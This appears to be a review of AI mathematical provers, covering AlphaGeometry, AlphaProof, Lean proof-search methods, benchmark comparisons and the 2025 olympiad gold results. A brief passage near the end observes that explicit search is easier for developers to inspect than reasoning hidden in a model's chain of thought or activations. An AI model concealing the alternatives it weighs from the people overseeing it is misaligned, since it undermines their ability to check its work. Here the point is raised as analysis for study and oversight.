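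Chervonyi and colleagues report that their geometry experts saw "superhuman creativity" in many of AlphaGeometry2's solutions. For one problem from the 2009 olympiad shortlist, which as far as the researchers knew had only computational solutions, AlphaGeometry2 added 13 points and then finished with simple reasoning about angles and ratios. But a program that tests thousands of unusual points will keep the few that work, so a surprising construction doesn't show that anything in the system understood in advance why it would help.

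### Solvers that set their own subgoals

Later systems have done slightly better on the same 50 problems. *Seed-Prover* (2025), a paper on a prover from the Chinese company ByteDance, reports that the prover's geometry component solved 43 of them. It also reports that this component solved the 2025 olympiad's geometry problem in two seconds, once people had translated the problem for it.

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, reached 44 with InternGeometry, which works quite differently. A general language model with 32 billion parameters reasons in prose, sends the engine either a construction or a statement to prove, and uses the result to choose its next step. A memory program condenses the earlier steps so the model can continue for up to 200 steps.

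Performance fell significantly when Zhao and colleagues let the model only add points, not propose intermediate statements. It also fell when they allowed fewer steps. These results are better evidence for planning within a proof than AlphaGeometry's, because the model sets subgoals and tries another approach when they fail. The subgoals are all statements about points, lines and circles.

InternGeometry needed only 13,000 geometry examples, compared with AlphaGeometry2's 300 million. That figure excludes everything its language model had learned beforehand, so it doesn't show that the system learned geometry from almost nothing. The system also relied on a large number of attempts. Zhao and colleagues gave it 256 at each problem, allowing up to 51,200 steps in total.

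### Clean experiments in a narrow field

These comparisons are possible because the engine always derives the same facts from the same diagram, so a researcher can change the source of the constructions without changing anything else. The training data can also be free of human proofs and ordinary prose. AlphaGeometry's original network had no information about people, computers or its own situation, yet it helped a system come close to the average gold medallist in geometry. This is evidence against the claim that problems of this difficulty require planning over real-world outcomes.

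The same narrowness makes it risky to generalise from geometry to other mathematics. In geometry, the engine can derive everything its rules imply in seconds, and Wu's method can in principle settle a problem without any search. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle every problem in mathematics as a whole. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) notes that the early olympiad systems depended heavily on reliable symbolic checking, both to generate training data and to search. *Aristotle* (2025), which describes a prover that reached gold-medal level in Lean, reports that both that prover and ByteDance's still handed geometry to a specialised subsystem.

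AlphaGeometry is also close to what Yudkowsky calls a "shallow mind", because its network can propose points for the deduction engine to test without understanding why any of them work. Its success therefore doesn't settle his disagreement with Ngo about deeper systems.

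## AlphaProof: reinforcement learning and tree search in Lean

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's general-purpose prover, works in Lean. Lean has no counterpart to AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, so AlphaProof has to choose each step of a proof and can choose badly. It is therefore a better test than AlphaGeometry of what hard mathematics requires. DeepMind announced the system in July 2024, and Hubert and colleagues described it in *Nature* in November 2025.

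### The network and the translator

A single neural network with 3 billion parameters reads a proof state as Lean prints it, proposes six tactics (the policy) and estimates how many steps the proof still needs (the value). After pre-training on code and mathematical text, the network learned by imitation from about 300,000 steps of human proofs in Mathlib.

To do better than imitate people, AlphaProof needed problems to practise on. A chess program can practise indefinitely from one starting position, but a prover needs many different theorems, and people had written relatively few competition problems in Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore built a system that automatically translates ordinary mathematical language into Lean, a process called autoformalization.

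Experts first translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro used those 50 as examples to generate reasoning for the rest, and the researchers fine-tuned a version of the model on the results. They then trained this translator further on problems that already had a correct Lean version. A version of AlphaProof using little compute tried to prove that each new translation was equivalent to the correct one, and the translations that passed became new training examples.

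Before the 2024 olympiad, Lean experts checked the translator's work on 50 representative olympiad problems and judged 60 per cent of its translations correct. The rate was 81 per cent in algebra and 33 per cent in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

The translator made many versions of each problem, turning about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. Translation mistakes did limited harm because AlphaProof could still practise on the altered statements. For example, if the translator changed "every prime above 2 is odd" into "every prime is odd", AlphaProof could disprove the new statement with 2 as the counterexample.

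### Learning from proofs and disproofs

In the main training loop, a program called the matchmaker picked a statement and randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove either the statement or its negation. AlphaProof then ran a tree search guided by its current network. If the search succeeded, each tactic in the proof became a training example, and the improved network guided later searches.

The matchmaker gives statements that AlphaProof proves only some of the time ten times the weight of statements it keeps failing to prove, and a thousand times the weight of those it reliably proves. The search budget starts at 250 simulations per attempt, each of which is one trip down the search tree. It grows by 17 per cent for each recent failure, up to 16,000.

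This loop took about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one of Google's AI processors running for a day. Producing the 80 million statements took another 100,000.

During training, the network learned much of what the search had found, so AlphaProof needed less search later. The final version solved about 30 per cent of past olympiad problems with 300 simulations each, while earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

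### Scoring a state with several goals

AlphaProof's search balances promising branches against less explored ones using nearly the same formula as REAP, the prover by Wang and colleagues. It also samples six more tactics from the network at states it visits often, which widens the search there.

When a tactic leaves several goals, AlphaProof scores the result by the longest branch. Suppose one tactic leaves two goals that need 6 steps each, and another leaves two goals that need 1 step and 11 steps. Adding up the branches would score both results −12, but AlphaProof scores them −6 and −11, so the first ranks higher. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule partly because it encourages the prover to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

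Next, the search chooses which goal to work on. It scores an ordinary branch by 0.99ʳ⁻¹, where r is the estimated number of steps left, but when it must prove every goal, it scores each one by 1 − 0.99ʳ⁻¹. The second score is 0 for the 1-step goal and about 0.096 for the 11-step goal, so the harder goal comes first, apart from an adjustment that gives neglected goals a turn. Starting with the harder goal makes sense because if it can't be proved, any work on the easy one is wasted.

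A single tactic can also handle a large part of a proof. One olympiad problem from 2020 is to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1 for positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d that add up to 1. Hubert and colleagues print a proof with only two tactics. The first uses a standard inequality from Mathlib to show that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The second calls `nlinarith`, which looks for a way to combine known inequalities, and gives it suggested expressions to use, such as the cube of a − b.

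The finished proof is therefore only two steps deep. Most of the difficulty is in writing the second tactic with the right suggestions, which the network does. `nlinarith` then runs its own small search.

Other proofs include steps that no mathematician would take. In its proof for an integral problem from the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates, AlphaProof splits the argument into two cases depending on whether any real numbers exist.

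### Practising for one problem

When a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning, which means it trains again on variants of that problem.

For example, the first problem of the 2024 olympiad asks for every real number α such that, for each positive whole number n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n. Here ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The answer is the even integers. An easier variant would assume that α is an integer. The sum is then α × n(n + 1)/2, which is a multiple of n only if α(n + 1)/2 is an integer. With n = 2 this is 3α/2, so α has to be even. This leaves out every α that isn't an integer, but the tactics that work here may also help with the full problem.

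AlphaProof's procedure has four stages:

1. Gemini reads the problem in Lean, along with examples from a collection of 791 problems paired with variants, and writes new variants. Some are simpler or more general than the original, and others are possible lemmas or similar problems.
2. Another program makes systematic changes to the assumptions and the goal. Promising variants then serve as models for more, for up to 15 rounds, which produces hundreds of thousands of variants.
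3. A copy of the trained network goes through the main training loop again, using only the original problem and its variants.
4. Once AlphaProof proves the original problem, it stops working on the variants.

This combines search and learning, because a tree search finds every proof, including the last one, while training keeps changing the network that guides it. Rute (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum, explained why this might work before DeepMind had published the details. Separate attempts at a proof share no information. Branches of one tree share their opening steps, but the search can still run into the same difficulty with similar goals in different branches. Training lets searches share what they find by making a tactic that worked in one place more likely in similar places.

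AlphaProof does not decide to practise, unlike a person who pursues a lasting goal by working on easier problems to prepare for a hard one. Its developers' programs start the training, generate the variants and assign the computers. The network only receives proof states and returns tactics and estimates. The extra training is a resource, like the additional calls to Lean that the imaginary `more_time` action provided, but AlphaProof has no action for requesting it.

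### The 2024 olympiad

DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the organisers released the 2024 problems. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The judges had indicated that they mainly cared whether the system could solve problems once they were stated formally. One combinatorics problem was so awkward to express in Lean that the experts did not manage it on the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator succeeded on three problems, the same three that AlphaProof went on to solve.

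Four of the five problems required finding an answer as well as proving it, but AlphaProof can only prove or disprove a definite statement. Gemini therefore generated 500 possible answers to each of the four. A wrong answer to the problem about α might be "all integers", which AlphaProof could disprove with α = 1 and n = 2, because the sum is then 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2. AlphaProof searched for ten minutes on each possible answer. It disproved 99 per cent of the wrong answers to that problem and 98 per cent of the wrong answers to the second problem, but only 7 per cent for the sixth.

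AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, each after two to three days of test-time reinforcement learning. Human contestants have nine hours for all six problems. One of the algebra problems was the hardest of the year, and only five contestants solved it. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The four solutions earned 7 points each, for a total of 28 out of 42, one point below the gold medal threshold.

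Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the problem selection committee, marked the solutions. Google DeepMind quotes Gowers as saying that finding such a non-obvious construction was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". Rute thought that training on variants was probably DeepMind's main advance over earlier provers.

### How much came from the network, search and extra training

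Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on 258 past olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and on 189 Putnam problems. The table gives the percentage solved with different amounts of compute per problem.

| Computing per problem | Olympiad | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 44.8 | 38.6 | 11.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 53.1 | 61.3 | 13.5 | 39.4 |
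| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 67.9 | 70.3 | 17.6 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 72.6 | 75.7 | 20.3 | 56.1 |

The three subject columns divide up the 258 olympiad problems. Some of these may have been easier for AlphaProof because its pre-training text might have included ordinary-language discussions of them. Hubert and colleagues kept Lean code out of that text and removed similar problems from the translated set, but only a new contest like the 2024 olympiad avoids the issue entirely.

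The trained network accounts for much of AlphaProof's success. With two minutes on one TPU, AlphaProof solved more than half as many olympiad problems as it did with 500 TPU-days, which is 360,000 times as much computing. The two-minute runs also used tree search, so their score does not measure the network alone. But earlier networks did much worse with the same kind of search, which suggests that a good network matters more than a large tree.

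Increasing AlphaProof's search compute 360-fold, from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, raised its score by 10.5 percentage points on the olympiad problems and 11.5 on the Putnam problems. The extra search helped most in number theory, where the score rose by almost 23 points, and hardly at all in combinatorics.

Training on variants raised the scores further, but it used at least 100 times as much computing as the longest search in the table. A fair comparison would give both methods the same amount, but we don't have one. Going from 2 minutes to 12 hours is about 8.5 doublings, so search gained about 1.2 points per doubling on the olympiad problems. Going from 12 hours to 50 days is another 6.6 doublings. The next table gives a rough estimate of what search would score if it kept gaining at the same rate.

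| Computing per problem | Olympiad: search (estimate) | Olympiad: training on variants | Putnam: search (estimate) | Putnam: training on variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 TPU-days | 52% | 54% | 48% | 46% |
| 500 TPU-days | 56% | 58% | 53% | 56% |

On this estimate, training on variants has only a small advantage over a longer search, and in one case it does worse. The estimate probably overstates how well a longer search would do, since a search that repeats the same mistakes should eventually stop finding new proofs. Rute also mentions an interview in which DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli said that earlier methods could not have solved the 2024 problems even with months of computing, but that remark doesn't cover a longer search with AlphaProof's own network. The published scores therefore show that training on variants works, but not how much better it is than spending the same computing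 on search.

AlphaProof is expensive. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind paper, gives a figure that implies a price of about $2.20 per TPU-hour. At that price, each problem costs about $26 for 12 TPU-hours of search, or about $26,000 for 500 TPU-days of training. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that solving the hardest problems takes days and that few academic groups could afford the main training.

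### Does hard mathematics need explicit search?

AlphaProof is close to a design that Yudkowsky described in 2021, in which a network recognises patterns and an outer program like AlphaZero directs the search. It solved three olympiad problems in 2024, so this design was sufficient for those problems. Showing that hard mathematics requires explicit search would take evidence that systems without it fail.

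DeepMind had already tried the same six problems with a Gemini-based system that reasoned in ordinary language. The company reported "great promise" but no score. A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad, according to *MaxProof*, a technical post from the AI company MiniMax.

By 2026, systems without a tree search had also overtaken AlphaProof in Lean. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple program that lets a language model edit a Lean file, see the errors and try again. When an attempt fails, the program gives the model a summary of what it has learned, but the model chooses what to try next.

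They tested h1 on 100 formalised research conjectures with known solutions, 50 of which AlphaProof had solved. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, h1 also solved 50, at an estimated cost of less than $0.30 per problem. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 78 of the conjectures and all six problems from the 2026 olympiad. The models' training data may have included solutions to some of the conjectures, but this is less likely for the olympiad problems, which were new.

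Tsoukalas and colleagues compared the two approaches on previously open problems. They first built a system in which Gemini could call AlphaProof, and it solved nine problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, or variants of them. They then tried simpler systems on the same nine. Gemini with feedback from Lean, but without AlphaProof, solved all nine, although at a higher cost on the hardest ones. AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none. The nine were selected because a system that included AlphaProof had solved them, which should, if anything, have favoured AlphaProof. However, the test used AlphaProof's tree search without its training on variants.

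Smaller Gemini models, used in the same simple way, also solved none of the nine. The newer approach therefore depends on a strong language model, and it might well have failed with the models available in 2024. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the more complicated system because simple loops were still doing poorly on competition problems when they planned their experiments.

These results count against Yudkowsky's forecast that a mathematician built like GPT-3 would need an outer program to direct its search, though current reasoning models have also had reinforcement learning, which GPT-3 lacked. The program around h1 keeps the model working but doesn't choose its next step. The model can still need a huge number of attempts, and one of h1's successful runs went through 1,123 rounds of summarising and starting again. These repeated attempts are search in Yudkowsky's broad sense, even though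 no program builds a tree.

Like AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof is evidence that solving problems this difficult doesn't require planning over real-world outcomes. Its network handles only proof states and tactics, and it helped solve the hardest problem of the 2024 olympiad. The evidence is less clear-cut than AlphaGeometry's because Gemini, a general language model, supplied the training statements, candidate answers and variants. But the prover received these only as statements to prove or disprove.

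Hubert and colleagues are cautious about extending their results to research. Competition problems use a fixed set of known concepts, while research mathematicians also build theories with new ones. The team considers it an open question how an AI could acquire a sense of which mathematics is interesting or beautiful.

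## Language-model provers: tree search against writing whole proofs

Since AlphaProof, Lean provers have used computing power in four main ways: building a tree of tactics, collecting many separate whole proofs from a model, having the model repair a failed proof using Lean's error messages, and splitting the theorem into lemmas. If tree search clearly beat the alternatives with the same computing power, that would suggest that hard proofs need an explicit search program. Few comparisons hold computing power equal, and those few show much smaller differences than the headline scores.

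### Four ways to prove one theorem

The first problem of the first IMO, in 1959, was to prove that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) can never be simplified, whatever whole number n is. A short proof uses the equation

3(14n + 3) − 2(21n + 4) = 1

Any number that divides both the top and the bottom of the fraction also divides the left side of this equation, so it divides 1.

Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, print a three-tactic proof of this theorem that their tree search found. The first tactic restates the goal in terms of numbers with no common factor, the second turns it into a hunt for two multipliers, and the third supplies −2 and 3. Their program uses best-first search, which is simpler than AlphaProof's method. It keeps a list of proof states, takes the one with the highest score, asks the model for tactics, runs them in Lean and adds the resulting states to the list.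 The score of a state that took L tactics to reach is

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L^α

Each p is the probability that the model gave to a tactic on the path, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to the useful first tactic and 0.3 to starting a proof by induction. The program follows the useful tactic, and the model gives 0.5 to the next one too. With α = 0, this two-step path scores log 0.25, or −1.39, which is worse than induction's −1.20, so the program goes back to try induction. With α = 0.5, the path's score improves to −0.98 and the program continues along it. If α were always 0, the search would favour short proofs, because every extra tactic lowers the total.

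With independent sampling, the model writes the whole proof at once. It might choose the multipliers 2 and −3, which give −1 instead of 1. Lean rejects the proof, and the model starts again with no record of the mistake.

A repair program returns the failed proof to the model with Lean's error message, which identifies the line with the equation. The model can then change the two signs and leave the rest unchanged.

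Lemma splitting begins with a plan. Here one lemma could be the equation, and another could be that any number dividing both a and b also divides 3b − 2a. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) describes a system that writes such a plan as a graph of lemmas, called a blueprint, and tries to prove them in parallel. If a lemma had the wrong signs, the prover could disprove it with n = 1. A model then revises the blueprint in response to the failures and keeps the lemmas already proved.

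Splitting a theorem into lemmas can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to prove it. If a model has an independent 1 per cent chance of proving each of two lemmas on any attempt, it will prove both together in about one attempt in 10,000. Proving them separately takes about 200 attempts on average. This assumes that a person or program has already found two true lemmas that together give the theorem, which may be the hardest part.

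Some recent systems combine these methods. When Lean rejects a whole proof, the program in *VERITAS* (2026) saves the steps before the first error as a new state in a search tree. *IneqAgent* (2026) describes a tree search over lemmas instead of tactics. The search scores an unfinished proof by giving equal weight to Lean's checks and to a language model's estimate of whether the remaining goals have become easier.

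### What pass@k measures

Pass@k, the share of problems that a system solves at least once in k attempts, rises quickly with k if the attempts are independent. A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about an 81 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts, and about a 99.4 per cent chance in 100.

A model with a 5 per cent success rate across a benchmark can have a much higher chance on some problems and no chance on others. If it always solves five of 100 problems and never solves the rest, its success rate per attempt is 5 per cent, but after 100 attempts at each problem it has still solved only five. The random choices in each attempt may be independent, but they all come from the same network with the same gaps in its knowledge, so fifty failures on a problem are a good reason to expect the next fifty attempts to fail too.

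Real provers fall between these extremes. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested a model with 8 billion parameters on MiniF2F, whose test set has 244 problems from school competitions, including the IMO. The model solved 84.6 per cent in 32 attempts and 90.2 per cent in 8,192. Making 256 times as many attempts solved only about a third of the remaining problems. If the model had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving each remaining problem on each attempt, it would have solved nearly all of them.

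In the later stages of training, Lin and colleagues saw pass@1 rise while pass@32 fell, because the model's proofs had become less varied. They restored some variety by averaging the trained model's parameters with those of the starting model.

### Repairing a proof or starting again

Lin and colleagues also compared writing separate proofs with repairing attempts, using a larger model with 32 billion parameters. A separate proof could take up to 30,000 tokens. In repair mode, the model could correct each attempt twice, within a total of 40,000 tokens.

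With 32 attempts, repair raised the MiniF2F score from 88.1 to 90.4 per cent. Without repair, the model needed 128 attempts to do as well, four times as many, although repair raised the token limit by only a third. On PutnamBench, which has roughly 660 Putnam problems written in Lean, repair raised the number solved in 32 attempts from 43 to 57.

With up to five repairs and 128,000 tokens, 32 attempts solved 92.7 per cent of MiniF2F, a slightly higher share than 8,192 separate proofs did. The score fell significantly when Lin and colleagues removed Lean's error messages, so the benefit came partly from those messages and not just from the extra tries.

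Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, found the same with general-purpose models. They built a simple loop, AxProverBase, and added one feature at a time, testing each version on 100 PutnamBench problems. Repair helped most, followed by memory of earlier attempts, which worked best when the model kept its own notes on what it had learned. Tools for searching Lean's library and the web helped less. The loop solved 54.7 per cent of the full benchmark in one run of up to 50 rounds with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

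Repairing a failed proof has drawbacks that a count of tokens can miss. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) points out that a model has to process the whole preceding conversation to generate each token, so tokens late in a long series of repairs take more compute. Its prover starts afresh on every attempt, and solved 59 PutnamBench problems with 64 attempts and 93 with 2,048. A model can also become anchored to a bad first attempt and keep patching it. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* presents tree search as a natural remedy for anchoring, because the program keeps several partial proofs and can return to any of them.

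### Does a tree help at equal cost?

*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compared using the same 7-billion-parameter model to write separate whole proofs with using it inside a tree search. When a proof failed in the tree version, the program cut it off at the first error and added the tactics that had worked to the tree. It then chose a point in the tree, gave the model Lean's proof state there and had it write the rest of the proof. The program gave a reward whenever the search reached a new proof state, which encouraged variety. The table gives MiniF2F scores for equal numbers of calls to the model.

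| Calls to the model per problem | Separate proofs | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| 25,600 | 58.4% | 59.6% |
| 102,400 | 60.2% | 62.7% |

Tree search made no difference at the smallest budget, and at the largest it solved about six more of the 244 problems than writing separate proofs. Removing either the reward for new states or the display of Lean's proof state cut the score to 61.1 per cent, only two problems ahead of separate proofs. So the tree helped mostly by giving the model useful information and discouraging repetition.

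*Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) treats independent sampling, repair and tree search as versions of one procedure. The theorem is the root of a tree, and each failed proof becomes a node. For each attempt, a program chooses a node, and the model either writes a new proof, if the node is the theorem, or repairs the failed proof. Always choosing the theorem produces independent proofs, and always choosing the latest failure produces a single chain of repairs. Choosing at random mixes the two, though on average only about five of 64 attempts start from scratch.

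They trained Lin's 32-billion-parameter model to repair its own failures, then gave it 64 attempts at each MiniF2F problem. Problems count as easy if the original model solved them within four attempts, medium if it needed up to 64, and hard if it failed. These are the numbers solved:

| How the program used 64 attempts | Easy (180) | Medium (26) | Hard (38) | All (244) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New proof every time | 180 | 20 | 4 | 204 |
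| One chain of repairs | 176 | 16 | 5 | 197 |
| Tree, random choices | 179 | 20 | 7 | 206 |
| Tree, choices by a value network | 180 | 22 | 10 | 212 |

A single chain of repairs did worst overall, because the model sometimes kept repairing a proof when a fresh start would have worked. Li and colleagues show that repair is worthwhile only when the model is more likely to fix a failed proof than to write a correct one from scratch. That is more likely on hard problems, where a fresh proof almost never works, but repairs rarely work there either. The model fixed about one in 300 cases of the most common error on those problems.

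The differences were much larger on PutnamBench. With 256 attempts, the random tree solved 104 problems, while the original model solved 41 by writing separate proofs. A version with extra training on complete proofs solved 44. The tree and the original model processed almost the same number of tokens, about a billion each, but the tree used only half as many output tokens, which are more expensive than input tokens. However, only the tree's model had been trained to repair proofs, and Li and colleagues don't report how it would have done on PutnamBench without the tree, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the tree and how much from the training.

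Comparing provers by money spent is fairer than comparing them by number of attempts, and *LEVER* (2026) tests lemma splitting this way. Its system organises lemmas in a graph and predicts the cost of each way of splitting the theorem. The comparison system keeps the whole proof and every error message in one conversation. Both used the same language model and price list, with a limit of $3 per problem that included money spent on abandoned lemmas. The splitting system solved more problems at almost every budget from $0.25 upwards. On one Putnam problem from 1972, it rejected its first plan on predicted cost alone and proved the theorem with a cheaper one, but such cases were rare.

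Splitting doesn't always use less compute, though. Requena and colleagues found that one run of their simple loop solved about as much of PutnamBench as Hilbert, a system that keeps splitting unsolved goals into smaller ones, while using about a hundredth as many tokens. The two systems use different language models, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison that changes only the method.

### Does a value network help?

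BFS-Prover has no value network, yet it solved 70.8 per cent of MiniF2F, while two earlier tree-search provers with value networks solved 65.9 and 68.4 per cent. A prover could therefore beat the competition of early 2025 without a value network. One might still have helped, because the systems also differed in their policy networks and training. BFS-Prover's training included ten rounds of expert iteration on about 900,000 statements, and the average length of the proofs it found grew from about 10 tactics in an earlier round to 17 in a later one.

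Li and colleagues isolate the effect better, because their random and value-guided trees use the same prover and the same number of attempts. They trained the value network on pairs of states, teaching it to rank later states above earlier ones in a successful series of repairs, and a fresh start above any failed proof whose repairs had not succeeded.

The value network raised the number of MiniF2F problems solved from 206 to 212. On PutnamBench it made no difference with 64 attempts, but with 256 it raised the number from 104 to 110. The gains were small, but the network took less than 0.1 per cent of the running time.

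A language model can also judge candidates. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) reports a system in which a model makes many short comparisons between pairs of candidates. The system solved 64 per cent of the theorems tested from HepLean, a physics project in Lean, while a baseline with nearly the same number of model calls solved 56 per cent. The system also used feedback from Lean, so the comparisons may account for only part of the difference.

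### Does long reasoning replace the tree?

DeepSeek's 2024 experiment also tested reasoning. In one mode the model wrote comments in ordinary language explaining its plan, and in the other it wrote only Lean code. With 102,400 calls per problem, the MiniF2F scores were:

| | Separate proofs | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Lean code only | 57.4% | 59.4% |
| With written reasoning | 60.2% | 62.7% |

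Reasoning and tree search each added two to three points, and each still helped when the other was used. But the reasoning was short, because the model could write at most 2,048 tokens.

Later models reason for much longer. DeepSeek's next prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, writes whole proofs without tree search. According to Requena and colleagues, its training broke hard theorems into subgoals and turned successful proofs of the subgoals into examples of reasoning. Lin and colleagues report that its 7-billion-parameter version solved 75.6 per cent of MiniF2F in 32 attempts, well above the older model of the same size with tree search and 102,400 calls. The largest version, with 671 billion parameters, solved 82.4 per cent in 32 attempts and 88.9 per cent in 8,192. Goedel-Prover-V2's 8-billion-parameter model later beat that largest version at both 32 and 8,192 attempts.

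These models also had better training, so longer reasoning may not be the only reason for their results. Requena and colleagues changed only the amount of reasoning. Raising Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning limit from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens helped as much as doubling the number of repair rounds and was considerably cheaper.

ByteDance's two versions of Seed-Prover show that further training can reduce the computing a prover needs. The first version solved 331 of 660 PutnamBench problems, using the equivalent of 18 days on one Nvidia H20 processor per problem. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that after large-scale reinforcement learning, the new version's agent solved 359 with far less computing. The complete new system, which also splits theorems into lemmas, solved 581 with up to 10 processor-days per problem.

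At least one of the strongest systems still uses something close to tree search. Harmonic's gold-medal-level prover, Aristotle, alternates it with informal reasoning, according to Requena and colleagues. We don't know whether Aristotle needed the search, because we have no test of the same model without it.

Long reasoning has replaced the tree of single tactics in many leading provers, but most still run inside a program that manages repairs or lemmas. Reasoning seems to make such programs more useful. When Requena and colleagues gave several Claude and Gemini models 20 separate tries at each problem, each model solved around 5 per cent of the problems. Inside a repair loop they all did much better, but the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models. Many of the Gemini models' errors came from importing parts of Lean's library that were out of date or didn't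 exist.

### Unequal budgets and worn-out benchmarks

"Attempt" means different things in different papers. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 allowed at most 2,048 tokens per attempt, while Goedel-Prover-V2 allowed up to 30,000. In BFS-Prover, one attempt was an entire tree search with up to 1,200 tactics, so its 2,048 attempts allowed about 2.5 million tactics per problem.

These counts also leave out Lean's own running time. *Keep the Proof State Live* (2026) reports 75 to 795 seconds for each branch when Lean has to reload its library and process the theorem again. Keeping Lean's state in memory can avoid most of this delay. Li and colleagues used a server that keeps Lean ready, and found the checking time negligible compared with the time their model took to write. A tree search over single tactics calls Lean much more often than a program that checks whole proofs, so its total running time depends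 heavily on avoiding these reloads.

The same model can get different scores in different papers. Lin and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter model solved 89.8 per cent of MiniF2F with 64 separate attempts at each problem, but it solved 84.4 per cent when Li and colleagues ran it with the same number of attempts. The teams' different versions of Lean may not fully explain the gap. It is larger than the benefit of tree search in any of the MiniF2F comparisons above, so a difference of a few points between two papers is very weak evidence that one method is better.

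Provers have also solved nearly all of MiniF2F and PutnamBench. By April 2026 the PutnamBench leaderboard credited Aleph Prover, from the company Logical Intelligence, with solving 500 problems on a budget of $100, 637 on $400 and 668 on $1,400. The highest count includes problems from 2025 that some other teams leave out. Requena and colleagues found no public paper describing how Aleph Prover works, so the best score on PutnamBench is not evidence for or against tree search.

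Most of the problems are old, so a language model's training data may have included published solutions, and AxProverBase could search the web for proof strategies while it worked. This inflates the scores, but it matters less when researchers compare two methods that use the same model, since the training data is the same for both.

### Is sampling just another kind of search?

A program that writes 8,192 proofs and keeps one that Lean accepts is searching, in Yudkowsky's broad sense. In the framework of Li and colleagues, it is a tree search in which every branch starts from the theorem. Strong results from whole-proof generation therefore show that hard mathematics can often be done without a tree of intermediate states, but not that it can be done without search.

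But the number of attempts limits how much this kind of search can help. With k attempts, success is at most k times as likely as with one. If a system has an even chance of proving a theorem in 32 attempts, each attempt must have at least a 1 in 64 chance of succeeding. A program typing random characters would have practically no chance of producing a valid proof of an olympiad problem, even with millions of attempts. The success of a system that needs only 32 attempts therefore comes mostly from what the network learned during training or from the reasoning it does before it answers.

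Tree search and lemma splitting don't have this limit, because they choose which partial results to build on at every stage. In the two-lemma example, a program with 200 tries could often prove a theorem that the model had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving in one attempt. To do this, the program needs to recognise partial success. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it is useful, so a value network or a language model has to judge its usefulness.

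Explicit search is also easier to inspect and control than implicit search. In an explicit search, ordinary code stores the alternatives and chooses among them, so developers can list every branch, cap the number of branches, or remove the search to see what happens, as in the ablations. When a model switches approaches within a chain of thought, people can read the text, but they can't be sure it includes every alternative the model evaluated. If a network compares alternatives without writing them out, people have to study its internal activity to detect the comparison.

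A search tree of tactics contains only Lean proof states, while a general language model reasoning for 30,000 tokens can also consider the people who will read its proof.

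## Olympiad gold in ordinary prose, without a proof checker

In July 2025, two language models reached the gold-medal threshold at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. An experimental model from OpenAI and an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 out of 42, with full marks on the same five problems and no marks on the sixth. A year earlier, experts had to translate the problems into Lean for AlphaProof, which then needed days of computing. The 2025 models read the official problem statements and worked within the contestants' time limit of two sessions of four and a half hours each.

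### Who marked the proofs, and what the companies disclosed

Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that IMO coordinators graded Gemini's solutions by the same criteria as the students' work. The IMO confirmed that the solutions were complete and correct, but it did not check the model or how Google had run it. Three former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs unofficially, and OpenAI then posted the proofs online, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). Of the 630 students, 26 scored higher than the two models, five of them with perfect scores.

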